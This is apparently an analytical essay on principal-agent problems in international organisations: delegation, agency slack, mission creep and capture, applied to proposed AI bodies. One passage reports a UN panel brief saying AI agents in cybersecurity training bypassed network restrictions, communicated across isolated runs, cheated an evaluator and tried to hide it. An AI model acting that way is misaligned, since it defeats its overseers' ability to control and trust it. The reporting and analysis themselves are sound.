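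States also disagree, so one body can have a different bias relative to each of them. Suppose state A wants t, state B wants t + 0.3, and the body again wants t + 0.2. Under full delegation, A loses 0.040 and B only 0.010. A ceiling of 0.8 would reduce A's loss to 0.029 but raise B's to 0.047. B would block the ceiling if it could, and A would probably then accept full delegation, since A would lose at least 0.083 from a decision made without the body's knowledge. Disagreement can therefore give an agent more discretion than it would get from a group of states that all shared A's preferences, and more than the ally principle would suggest. If the two states were much further apart, no delegation would suit both.

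### When staff who object gain discretion

States often ask the staff of existing organisations to help design new ones. Johnson and Urpelainen (2014), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, found that these staff can win wide discretion even when they openly oppose what the states want, which contradicts the ally principle.

In the worked example, using the expert's knowledge takes no effort. Johnson and Urpelainen assume instead that designing an organisation takes effort that staff could spend on their own work, and that the new organisation may take over some of their tasks. If staff take part without trying hard, the new organisation works no better than one that states designed alone. States can make the effort worthwhile by letting staff shape the result, for example by giving them seats on the new organisation's board.

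The argument applies only to staff who want a smaller change than the states do, whom Johnson and Urpelainen call conservative, and only if helping is a burden to them. As these staff become more content with the status quo, states must either offer them more discretion or do without their help. Staff who want a bigger change than the states do, or who lose little by helping, will work hard anyway, and the ally principle again applies to them.

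Johnson and Urpelainen test this on three cases. In 1993 wealthy donor states wanted one new body to take over the AIDS programmes of the World Health Organization, the World Bank and four other UN agencies. The staff objected, and one American diplomat compared dealing with them to "trying to turn around the Queen Mary". The donors threatened to cut off funds, but the threat was not credible because they needed the agencies' expertise and local contacts. The donors then let the six agencies design the new body, UNAIDS. Staff first wanted to choose the board themselves. In the final design, states rotate through 22 seats and each founding agency has a permanent one. Civil society groups also have seats, which was new for a UN body.

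The International Energy Agency had an easier start. After the oil embargo of 1973, France and Britain blocked the release of oil from a stockpile that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) administered. OECD staff wanted a new agency as much as most member states did, and it would not take away their existing work. States gave them a large part in designing it, as the ally principle would predict. The staff also secured the right for the OECD's head to nominate the new agency's director.

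Staff of the UN Environment Programme wanted more ambitious rules on marine pollution in the Caribbean than the United States did. The Reagan administration cut its contribution to their budget and examined their proposals closely. The convention that followed in 1983 lacked the specific targets the staff had asked for.

The article's 2012 manuscript also describes a random sample of 180 international organisations. Johnson and Urpelainen used keywords in a standard yearbook to sort them by how much expertise they needed. Words such as "satellite" or "research" marked an organisation as technical, and words such as "forum" or "minister" marked it as political. The researchers then recorded who had designed each organisation.

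| Need for expertise | Organisations | States alone | Staff in a support role | Staff with a real say in the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| Ordinary | 102 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| High | 39 | 23% | 56% | 21% |

States seldom give staff a real say in designing a political forum. The link between expertise and discretion is weaker among other organisations, where staff had a real say slightly less often in highly technical ones than in ordinary ones. The overall correlation between expertise and discretion is 0.27, and a link remained when Johnson and Urpelainen compared organisations from similar periods and policy areas. They coded doubtful cases as a support role, which may hide some of the staff's influence.

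These figures do not test the claim about staff who object, because the data do not measure what the staff wanted. That claim rests mainly on the UNAIDS case, which supports it well because the donors tried threats before they offered discretion. But it is only one case, and the six agencies in it each held knowledge that the others lacked. Johnson and Urpelainen expect staff to have much less leverage when several organisations can offer the same expertise, or when states can develop it themselves.

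Both conditions could matter for an AI agency. Few secretariats have much experience of testing advanced AI, so states would need them mostly for their knowledge of how to run an international organisation, which many secretariats have. Fewer know how to carry out inspections. If states needed the IAEA's staff for that knowledge, the staff would have more leverage, though they might not oppose an AI agency that took none of their work.

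Johnson argues in *Organizational Progeny* that international staff can use their part in designing a new organisation to make it harder for states to control, even though these staff are probably under more explicit state control than any other non-state group in global governance. On the board of UNAIDS, for example, states hold only some of the seats. Staff may do this to protect their jobs, but Ege (2020), in *What international bureaucrats really want*, notes that Johnson says they also want effective policies. A body that is harder for states to control may do its job better, for instance if it must report things that powerful members would rather hide.

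The effects can last a long time, because international institutions change slowly and rarely close. Johnson, in *An Abdication of Global Governance*, therefore wants governments, staff and the public to discuss openly whether and how staff should help design new institutions. Her research also suggests that staff usually have a smaller role when the new organisation deals with security, so governments would probably control the design of an AI inspectorate more closely than that of a scientific panel.

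## How agents come to act against their principals' wishes

Even when states design a body carefully, it may do things they do not want. Hawkins and colleagues call this agency slack, which they define as "independent action by an agent that is undesired by the principal". Its two main forms are shirking, in which the agent puts as little effort as it can into the task, and slippage, in which it shifts results away from what the principal wants and towards its own preferences.

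Slack differs from the discretion and autonomy that make it possible. Hawkins and colleagues describe a commander who orders her lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics to him, which gives him considerable discretion. Suppose she also loses sight of him once he crosses a ridge. His autonomy then covers everything he could do there before she found out and stopped him, including things that would help her. If he sits in a ditch and reports heavy resistance, he is shirking. If he takes a different hill because he thinks it matters more, that is slippage. If he takes the wrong hill because he misread the map, that is an honest error and not slack, though the commander sees the same result as she would with slippage.

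An agent with a lot of discretion may still have little autonomy. If a principal lets its agent choose its methods but checks everything it does, that agent can have less autonomy than one whose principal writes detailed rules and never checks.

Unauthorised action by an agent is not always slack. When negotiations stalled during the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, the secretariat drafted its own text, which became the reference point for the talks. Venzke's *International Bureaucracies from a Political Science Perspective* gives this as an example of a secretariat acting without any formal basis, but with the acquiescence of at least some members. Drafting the text was not slack if the members welcomed it.

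### Preferences, information and mandates

An agent has a reason to slack only if it wants something its principals do not. The staff of international organisations often want different things from the states they serve, partly because of rules those states have made. The UN Charter forbids the organisation's staff to take instructions from any government, and Venzke notes that many other organisations have a similar rule. States also hire specialists. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) draw on earlier research to argue that professionals with similar training come to share a worldview, which can separate them from the governments they serve. By contrast, Heldt, Mello and colleagues expect officials on loan from a government to put that government's interests first.

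In *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations*, Jankauskas (2021) objects that researchers usually take this conflict for granted. Jankauskas and several co-authors studied eight organisations using documents and 131 interviews with staff. They measured control by factors such as how often governing bodies meet and whether states have a say in senior appointments. They measured behaviour separately, by whether staff searched for new problems to work on or sought outside support for their own proposals. Staff were not always obedient under tight control or opportunistic under loose control.

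The staff may have described themselves too favorably in the interviews. The indicators also measure initiative more than harm, and states may want a secretariat that looks for new problems. Even so, the findings are a good reason to check whether an agent's preferences conflict with its principals' before assuming they do.

An agent can often act on such preferences because it has information that its principals lack. The World Bank, for example, turns economic data into ratings of whether countries are eligible for loans. Venzke points out that others may accept these ratings because they cannot gather the same information themselves. If the staff's judgement were slanted, a government might suspect it but would struggle to prove it.

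A vague mandate makes it even harder to prove that an agent has acted against its principals' wishes. UNESCO's purpose is to contribute to peace and security by promoting collaboration through education, science and culture, and almost any programme could fit that description. The International Telecommunication Union has a much more precise mandate, which includes allocating bands of radio frequencies, and a government could easily tell if the union stopped doing so.

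An agent with a flexible mandate can still slack, because slack depends on what principals want, and a mandate may express that badly. Heldt and colleagues consider the opposite argument, that such an agent can hardly slack because it has no precise instructions to exceed. States sometimes write a vague mandate because they could not agree on a clearer one, and they may then be just as unable to agree that the agent has misread it.

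### When states cannot agree on a correction

An agent may get its way even when everyone can see what it does, if its principals disagree about what it should have done instead. Suppose an agent sets a standard on a scale from 0 to 10 for five states, whose ideal standards are 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Each state prefers standards closer to its ideal. The agent's choice stands unless enough states agree on the same replacement.

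Under simple majority, three states are enough to overrule the agent, so the agent's choice stands only if it is 5. If the agent chooses 6, the states at 0, 3 and 5 all prefer 5 and can vote for it. If the agent chooses 4, the states at 5, 7 and 10 can do the same.

If four of the five states must agree to overturn the agent's choice, any choice from 3 to 7 stands. A choice of 6, for example, stands because only three states want anything lower and only two want anything higher. The states at 0, 3, 5 and 7 would all vote to replace a choice of 8 with 7. A two-thirds rule like the OPCW's would also require four votes out of five.

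Under unanimity, the state at 10 blocks every reduction and the state at 0 blocks every increase, so no choice from 0 to 10 can be overturned.

Corrections also take effort, because states have to find out what the agent did, negotiate a replacement and vote on it. Suppose each state finds this effort as bad as a standard one point further from its ideal. Under simple majority, the state at 5 will no longer bother to overturn a 6, so the agent can move the standard one point further in either direction without being overturned. The table shows what an agent would choose if its ideal standard were 9.

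| Votes needed to change the standard | Choices that survive | Agent's choice if correction is free | Agent's choice if correction costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Only 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 9 |

The agent wants the same thing in every row. Only the states' ability to stop it changes.

Disagreement also makes it hard to say what a collective principal wants. If the agent moves from 5 to 7 under the four-vote rule, three states lose and two gain. The three may call this slippage, but the agent has not defied any wish the group agreed on.

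UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a full member in 2011 raises the same difficulty. Heldt and colleagues present the admission as slippage, because the US government believed the secretariat had moved policy away from US preferences. But UNESCO's member states voted for it, so it seems more accurate to say that the United States, a powerful member, was outvoted.

In the example, the agent's choice stands until states change it. But if an agent needs states to keep renewing its authority, a state can use its veto against the agent. Several US administrations accused the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in World Trade Organization disputes, of making up its own rules. Members appointed its judges by consensus, so the United States could block new appointments on its own, and by the end of 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals.

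### The tactics agents use

Agents can also try to gain more freedom to act. Hawkins and Jacoby (2006), in *How agents matter*, complain that principal-agent theorists had made few direct claims about agents. The standard description was still the economist Oliver Williamson's "self-interest seeking with guile". Hawkins and Jacoby point out that agents not only hide what they know and do but also use some strategies quite openly. Venzke names three tactics: interpreting mandates, buffering information and cooperating with third parties.

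The European Court of Human Rights reinterpreted its rules openly. The governments that created it did not let individuals bring cases or appear before it. A separate commission screened complaints and presented them. In its first case, decided in 1961, the Court let the commission relay the complainant's views, although Ireland protested. About ten years later it let a complainant's lawyer assist the commission, and in 1982 it changed its own procedure so that complainants could have their own representation. A protocol in which governments gave individuals more access came into force only in 1994.

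Each of these steps was small, which helps explain why the tactic worked. In the five-state example, an agent that moves the standard by less than the cost of a correction will not provoke one. If states come to accept the new position as normal, the agent can move the standard again. Using this tactic to take on new tasks is called mission creep.

Buffering keeps monitors away from what the agent is doing. Heldt and colleagues cite Hawkins and Jacoby for the idea that agents with outside contacts have reason to build "dualist" structures, which shield unwanted behaviour from their principals. Control over internal evaluation could serve the same purpose. Jankauskas records that, under a 2014 charter, the head of the IAEA approves the annual work plan of the agency's oversight office. At the UN Development Programme, by contrast, a board of member states approves the evaluation office's programme.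 The IAEA's arrangement would let its head leave an awkward evaluation out of the plan, though it is not proof of slack.

Outside allies can give an agent information and political support that its principals do not control. For instance, a secretariat might persuade campaign groups to back its proposal before governments have discussed it. However, Heldt and colleagues concede that outsiders who can see an agent's work may also report its misbehaviour to states. Outsiders may also come to steer the agent, which is a form of capture.

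### Evidence from sixteen UN institutions

Earlier comparative studies of how organisational features lead to slack covered only a few organisations. Heldt and colleagues compared sixteen UN institutions, using 23 reports by the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that evaluates UN organisations. They counted the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganisation, which made seventeen cases.

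Because slack is hard to observe directly, the researchers looked for four reactions by member states: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and cutting staff. An organisation scored 0 if they found none of these, 0.3 for one, 0.7 for two and 1 for three or more, with extra weight for reactions that the reports stressed. A score above 0.5 counted as slack.

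They then scored each organisation on whether it controlled its own hiring, how widely it spread authority among its departments, how much access it gave outsiders and how vague its mandate was. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, searches for combinations of conditions that consistently accompany an outcome. It found two:

- **Control over hiring and wide outside access.** This combination fits seven cases, including the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union.
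- **Control over hiring, authority spread among departments and a vague mandate.** This fits three cases, which are the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), its intellectual property organisation and UNESCO. UNESCO also fits the first combination.

Together the combinations account for nine of the eleven cases of slack. Both include control over hiring, which does most of the work on its own:

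| | Slack | Little or no slack |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation controls its own hiring | 10 | 1 |
| States control hiring | 1 | 5 |

The exception in the top row is the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Its leaders controlled hiring but relied heavily on short-term contracts, issuing 6,477 in the year to June 2001, almost twice the number of regular staff. Heldt and colleagues suggest that high turnover kept many workers from absorbing the secretariat's outlook. The organisation was also centralised, gave outsiders little access and had a precise mandate.

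The other exception is the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Donor states controlled much of its hiring by attaching conditions to their money, but it received the highest score for slack. It was formed in 1997 by merging two bodies and still had many duplicate functions, so its leaders could easily shift blame from one part to another.

The evidence that the other conditions matter is weaker. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had the same combination of features as the FAO, but it counts as a case of slack and the FAO does not. The scores differ because the IMO's members cut its budget and also hired an outside evaluator. If the FAO's members had also hired an evaluator, control over hiring would have accompanied slack in all eleven cases.

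States may also react in these ways for reasons unrelated to slack, as Heldt and colleagues acknowledge. One of UNCTAD's indicators was a fall in voluntary contributions from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010. The financial crisis came between those years, so donors may have had less to give. UNCTAD would still count as a case of slack without that indicator, but the example shows how uncertain each indicator is. Much of the evidence for both hiring and slack came from the same inspection reports, so an inspector with a low opinion of an organisation could have affected both scores.

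The IAEA, a common model for an international AI agency, scored low on all four conditions and only 0.3 for slack. That fits the pattern, but it is weak evidence about whether the agency would have slacked under different rules.

### Obedience or anticipation

An agent that never provokes its principals may agree with them, or it may have anticipated what they would punish. Under simple majority in the five-state example, an agent that wants 9 chooses 5 because states would overturn anything else, and an agent that wants 5 also chooses 5. States punish neither, and an observer who sees only the standard cannot tell which agent chose it.

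Researchers even disagree about what it shows when an agent anticipates states' reactions. Jankauskas notes that principal-agent scholars have concentrated on states because they assume that agents foresee these reactions and adjust to avoid sanctions. On that view, anticipation is a sign that control is working. But one of the six indicators of opportunism that Jankauskas and co-authors use is whether staff anticipate states' interests to get their drafts past those states. Both readings can be right. Because it anticipates states' reactions, the agent that wants 9 stays at 5 under simple majority but moves to 7 when four votes are needed.

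Two organisations in the UN comparison scored zero for slack, apparently for opposite reasons. Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization were closely involved in running it, so its staff had little room to slack. At the World Food Programme, Jankauskas found that states trusted the agency and used softer, more informal controls. States that trust an agent may also look less hard for slack, so the programme's zero could partly reflect limited checking.

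Counting punishments is least reliable as a measure of slack when principals disagree, which is also when the theory expects a lot of it. If an agent moves from 5 to 7 under the four-vote rule, the states cannot agree to punish it, so it will look obedient unless individual states react on their own.

A change in the rules would provide better evidence. If states began to require four votes instead of three, an agent that wanted 9 would move to 7, while one that wanted 5 would stay where it was. Researchers can also compare what principals said they wanted with what the agent did. This comparison is difficult for a scientific panel, since states asked for its findings because they did not know what the findings should be.

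Actions that principals did not want can also turn out well. Heldt and colleagues cite the European Central Bank's active role in the euro crisis to argue that going beyond precise instructions is sometimes crucial. If the principals later approve of what the agent did, they may no longer regard it as slack.

### Slack in an AI panel, a testing institute and an inspectorate

Suppose states ask a scientific panel to summarise the evidence on AI and jobs without recommending any policy, and suppose broad surveys show small effects so far while a few studies of young workers show large ones. Most panel members favour government retraining programmes, so they put the studies of young workers in the summary and leave the surveys for a later chapter. Every sentence is accurate, but this is slippage, because the members chose the emphasis to promote a policy. If they had chosen it because they believed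 the surveys were too slow to detect recent changes, it would be an honest judgement, even though the published text could be identical.

A testing institute could shirk for some time without anyone noticing. Suppose several governments ask it to test a model's safeguards in twelve languages, using questions written by native speakers. To save time for research they find more interesting, the staff run the English questions through translation software and report results for all twelve languages. The governments receive a complete table and see nothing wrong. A government could discover the shortcut by asking native speakers to read the questions in its language, but only if the institute shared the questions.

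Suppose an inspectorate checks that states respect a limit on training very large AI models. Its inspectors find that a data centre has used far more electricity than its records explain. The inspectorate's leaders want to stay on good terms with the host government, which must approve their next visit, so they blame a faulty meter in the record and investigate no further. This is slippage, because they have put their own wish for access ahead of the member states' wish to know what happened. If the discrepancy later leaked, a majority of members might want to reopen the case, but under a two-thirds rule the host government and its allies could block them with just over a third of the votes.

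## Mission creep

An agent that reinterprets its mandate in small steps may end up doing work that states never gave it. Mission creep is the growth of a body's tasks beyond its mandate, driven by the body rather than its principals. Governments mostly use the term as a complaint. US officials made this complaint about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2023, as Liu (2026) recounts in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, and a senior Treasury official said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". But a government may also complain of mission creep just because it dislikes a body's findings, so a test that does not depend on who is complaining is useful.

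### How to recognise it

A body's growth is mission creep only if the new task lies outside its mandate and the body took it on unasked. A task is within the mandate if the states that wrote the mandate would have recognised the task as part of it. States that vote for a new task, or ask for it before the body begins, are extending the mandate themselves. Mission creep is also agency slack only if the principals do not want the extra work, and sometimes they welcome it.

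| Task | Within the mandate? | Who started it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear techniques to develop seeds (IAEA) | Yes | Makes no difference | Ordinary work |
| Identifying who used chemical weapons in Syria (OPCW) | Disputed | Member states, by a vote in 2018 | Expansion by states |
| Work on vaccines (IMF) | No, according to the US government | IMF leaders | Attempted mission creep |

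Mission creep is harder to judge when a mandate is open. The IMF may consider whatever is important to a country's wider economy, which could cover "virtually every aspect of an economy", according to an Australian Treasury paper quoted by Liu. A reading of an open mandate is reasonable only if it still excludes something. Drafts from the negotiations can help because they show which limits states considered.

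A body can also expand beyond its mandate without changing its subject. For example, a panel that is supposed to summarise research on accidents would do this if it started investigating accidents itself.

### Conviction or permission

The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore gave the best-known explanation of why international bodies expand, in a 1999 article and their 2004 book *Rules for the World*. They argue that bureaucracies have authority of their own because people trust impersonal rules and expert knowledge. Staff use that authority to decide what counts as a problem, such as who is a refugee or why an economy is failing, and their shared culture affects which solutions they consider.

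On this account, an organisation can expand even if nobody on its staff wants a bigger budget. Suppose IMF economists lend to a country that is short of foreign currency, and the shortage returns. They trust their model, so they blame something it left out, perhaps tax collection, and add tax conditions to the next loan. If that loan fails too, they add conditions on the courts. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the IMF's work grew in roughly this way, with each failure leading to more tasks.

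Scholars who emphasise state control reply that organisations grow like this only where powerful members permit or want it. The Asian Development Bank, for example, now calls itself the region's climate bank, and Japan, its most influential member, has used the bank to promote low-carbon technology. Liu adds that culture alone cannot explain why banks with similar mandates behave so differently. The Islamic Development Bank faces the same climate problem but gives it less attention.

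Staff may expand a body's mission out of conviction or because a powerful state permits it. Either account can explain growth after it has happened, but they differ more clearly when that state loses interest. The first predicts that staff will keep expanding the mission, and the second predicts that they will stop.

### Evidence from job postings

Leaders of an international organisation cannot change its mandate, but they can change whom they hire and what those people do. Liu argues that they do this to win attention and resources from the "major principal", the member state whose support matters most. Staff depend on that support for their careers and for the chance to do work that matters. Liu tested this argument with 630,500 job postings from 234 international organisations between 2007 and 2024.

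To measure what each organisation worked on, Liu trained a language model on 3,106 hand-coded job postings and used it to sort the rest into 27 topics. A job that covered agriculture, development and trade counted as one third of each. Liu then averaged these shares across an organisation's postings in each quarter to measure its focus on each topic.

Liu then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change after an event. Suppose the share of work on AI rises from 4% to 20% in organisations that the event affects and from 1% to 3% in organisations far removed from AI. The affected group gained 16 points, but the other group's gain suggests that 2 of those would have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 14. Liu's equation extends this to many organisations and quarters:

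Y_it = α + β(Treated_i × Post_t) + γ_i + δ_t + ε_it

Y is organisation i's focus on the topic in quarter t, and β is the effect of the event. γ captures lasting differences between organisations, δ captures anything that affected all of them in the same quarter, α is a constant, and ε is random error. The design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event, and Liu found that their earlier trends were generally consistent with this.

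The event was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for AI and the 2015 Paris negotiations for climate. For AI, Liu left out organisations that already specialised in AI or telecommunications and used 24 bodies with mandates far from AI, such as UNAIDS, as the comparison group. Liu treated the largest economy among an organisation's members as its major principal, and used that state's speeches to the UN General Assembly to judge whether it had begun to prioritise the issue. A further comparison covered organisations led by the United States after Donald Trump's election in November 2016.

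| Event | Organisations | Change in focus, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | Major principal gave AI more priority | +23.7 on AI and telecommunications |
| Paris negotiations | Major principal gave climate more priority | +14 on climate |
| Trump's election | US-led development organisations | −26.1 on climate |
| Trump's election | All US-led organisations | −8.6 on climate, not statistically significant |

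Liu found no significant expansion where the major principal had not made the issue a priority, and concludes that organisations expand only when that principal does. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimate for organisations whose major principal showed no new interest in climate is imprecise and does not rule out some growth.

The AI result needs more caution than the climate one. There were so few AI jobs that Liu combined them with telecommunications jobs, which probably account for most of the increase. Liu also made an exception for the United States, China and Indonesia, counting them as uninterested in general multilateral governance of AI even though all three mentioned AI in their speeches. This judgement is plausible, but the result may depend heavily on it because the United States is the largest economy in many organisations. Some of the organisations that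 expanded were European, such as the European Banking Authority, and EU legislation might have given them more digital work anyway. Liu did find that leaving out the European Commission made no difference.

Staff usually seem to have started the mission creep. Liu compared climate hiring in 90 organisations with their earmarked contributions, which donors give for a particular purpose. More climate money in one year did not lead to more climate hiring in the next. States can signal what they want without earmarking money, but interviews with 14 staff members also suggested that the push came from senior managers. Two former IMF leaders said that when there was no crisis, the leadership had to "look for other things to do".

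So Barnett and Finnemore seem to be right that staff often start the expansion, but it rarely seems to last without a powerful state's support, as those who emphasise state control argue. The evidence for contraction is weaker, since it is statistically significant only for development organisations.

Staff can also misjudge what a powerful state wants, because a state may care about an issue and still prefer that another organisation deal with it. The US complaint about the IMF in 2023 came from the Biden administration, which supported international cooperation on climate but did not want the IMF to become the expert on it.

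By Liu's measure, about 40% of the IAEA's job focus is on subjects other than energy, including health and agriculture. Much of this is work that states intended rather than mission creep, because the IAEA's statute directs it to promote the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity".

### How UN agencies compete over AI

AI affects so many subjects that several UN agencies can reasonably interpret their mandates to cover it. UNESCO can approach it through education and ethics, and the International Telecommunication Union through networks and technical standards.

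Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that shrinking donor contributions encourage agencies to fight over mandates. In his account, they lobby governments to take negotiating positions that would strengthen one agency at another's expense, and they give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules.

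The test for mission creep is weak when agencies lobby. If an agency persuades governments to vote it a new task, the record will show states expanding its mandate, even though the idea came from the agency. A researcher would need to know who drafted the proposal. Competition may also restrain agencies, since each has a reason to object when another moves into its area.

The choice of a secretariat for the UN Panel is one example of this competition. Oweke reports that governments did not want to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on all the agencies that work on AI. The negotiating texts fit this account. The UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft referred only to capacities across the UN system, while the July draft added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI by name.

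The office still ended up coordinating the secretariat, which includes members from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Oweke says governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel describes the secretariat's role as also including "other substantive support" when the Panel asks for it.

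The office's role is hard to call mission creep, because the resolution left it to the Secretary-General to arrange the support and did not exclude the office. However, if Oweke is right about what governments wanted, many of them had tried to keep that role from the office.

### The UN Panel's first thematic brief

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, on a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

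The Panel used disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It explained how training can produce goals that developers did not intend, but it did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control. It also reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, presenting them as options for decision-makers, not recommendations.

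The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Neither the UN nor its member states had to review or approve the findings. The press release used stronger language than a typical scientific summary. It said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

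The UN General Assembly mandated the Panel to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel presents these in one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", and they must inform policy without prescribing it.

There is a serious case that the brief exceeded this mandate. Company disclosures about an incident that ended only two months earlier are not research in the usual sense, and explaining one event is closer to an accident inquiry than to a synthesis. The mandate can also be read as making briefs part of the annual report, but the Panel published this one separately and timed the release for when governments would notice it most. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so the Panel could reach a wide audience with less thoroughly checked work.

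The limit on prescription is another difficulty. In the press release, Panel member Qinghua Lu said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". UN News then reported that the Panel had called for safeguards to be adapted, and Global Issues republished the story as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The brief made no recommendations, but readers of that headline would probably not have guessed this.

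Two days later the Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio did not present these proposals as the Panel's. But governments may find it hard to distinguish a co-chair's views from the Panel's when the co-chair speaks in the same week that the Panel publishes.

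The case that the brief was within the mandate is stronger. The Panel analysed material that others had published and compared it with earlier studies, but did not investigate the breach itself. A reasonable reading of "existing research" can cover that work. Nobody asked for the brief, but the mandate lets the Panel decide when one is necessary, so the lack of a request alone does not put it outside the mandate.

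The drafts support this reading. The June 2025 text already contained the words "thematic briefs as it deems necessary". By July negotiators had inserted "evidence-based" earlier in the same sentence and changed several nearby provisions, but they kept those words. Oweke, who took part in UN negotiations on AI, also understands the briefs as a way to report developments between annual reports. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced that it would publish briefs on "developments as they arise". The announcement gave governments two months to object.

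Publishing the brief was not mission creep by the test. The publicity came closer to the limit, because Lu's statement told people what they needed to do. The Panel would cross the limit more clearly if it began interviewing company staff about incidents or collecting confidential incident reports. It may come under pressure to do so, since it found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Barnett and Finnemore would expect experts who identify such a gap to want to fill it. If the General Assembly asked the Panel to fill it, the expansion would come from states.

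Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the most detailed criticism of the brief, though on a different issue, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the Panel chose a case that made AI agents look like a new kind of danger. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They also object that the Panel read motives into the agents' text, despite a note that words such as "cheat" were only shorthand. They wanted more attention to corporate liability and less to technical fixes.

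If Tucker and colleagues are right, the problem is slippage in what the Panel chose to emphasise, not growth in its tasks. The Panel did discuss liability, and in its press release it named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. They still have a point about emphasis, since the Panel also called the agents' goals the more serious concern. But the brief they would prefer, one that argued for holding companies liable, would be more prescriptive than the one the Panel published.

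### How governments reacted

No government appears to have commented publicly on the brief, although AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that week, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same publication also reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is close to a charge of mission creep, but Kratsios was speaking about international forums in general. President Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

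Other governments wanted international bodies to do more. According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for a single set of global standards. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China does not oppose oversight within the UN. The United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, which suggests they may prefer to handle such incidents between themselves.

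The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that governments accepted the brief. Many may not have read it closely, and governments can object later, in their regular discussions with the co-chairs or when they review the Panel's mandate in the session that opens in September 2027.

Liu's theory would not have predicted the brief. The United States has the largest economy in the UN and opposes global governance of AI, so staff who wanted its support would have avoided the subject or treated it more quietly. But Panel members serve three-year terms and do not need promotion within the UN, so professional conviction, as Barnett and Finnemore describe it, better explains what they did. The agencies that supply the secretariat have budgets to protect, and their staff have careers to protect, so Liu's theory would predict more caution from them.

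## Capture by states, companies, donors and professions

Capture is the lasting diversion of a body's decisions from its stated purpose to the interests of one state, industry, donor or professional group. A captured agent serves someone else's interests, sometimes without realising it, whereas a panel that chooses its emphasis out of professional conviction is still following its own judgement. Some critics of the UN Panel worry that its emphasis suits particular companies, donors or governments. If they are right and the pattern lasts, that would be capture.

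### What proof requires

The idea of capture comes from research on national regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. Anyone alleging capture must therefore say what the public interest required and show that decisions moved away from it because of the industry. For an international body, the purpose stated in its mandate can stand in for the public interest.

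Suppose an international testing body fails 30% of the AI models it receives from most countries but only 10% of those from country X, which pays much of the body's budget. This could be a sign of capture, or X's developers could be building safer models. The case for capture is stronger if outside testers repeat the tests and fail 30% of X's models too. But the staff may have made an honest mistake, so a critic would also need evidence that X caused the difference, such as messages from X asking staff to relax a threshold.

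Many accusations of capture show only that an agency's decisions matched what an industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observe that several generations of research have found such correlations, but that scholars still have great difficulty demonstrating capture. The review *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* notes that the definition of capture is hard to meet. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. The closest they found was the US Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, and even there the evidence was weaker than most people assume.

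Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong if the regulation does more harm than good, and weak if the regulation still helps the public but less than it could. They suspect that most regulators are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. The distinction affects the remedy. According to ProMarket, an agency should guard against both kinds, but capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation.

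### A powerful state's informal influence

Randall Stone's 2011 book *Controlling Institutions* explains how a powerful state can get its way without changing any rules. The United States has about a sixth of the votes at the IMF. Stone argues that it normally leaves the staff to run the Fund but intervenes informally when a country it cares about needs a loan urgently. Other members tolerate this because they want the United States to stay committed to the Fund, and because it does not happen too often.

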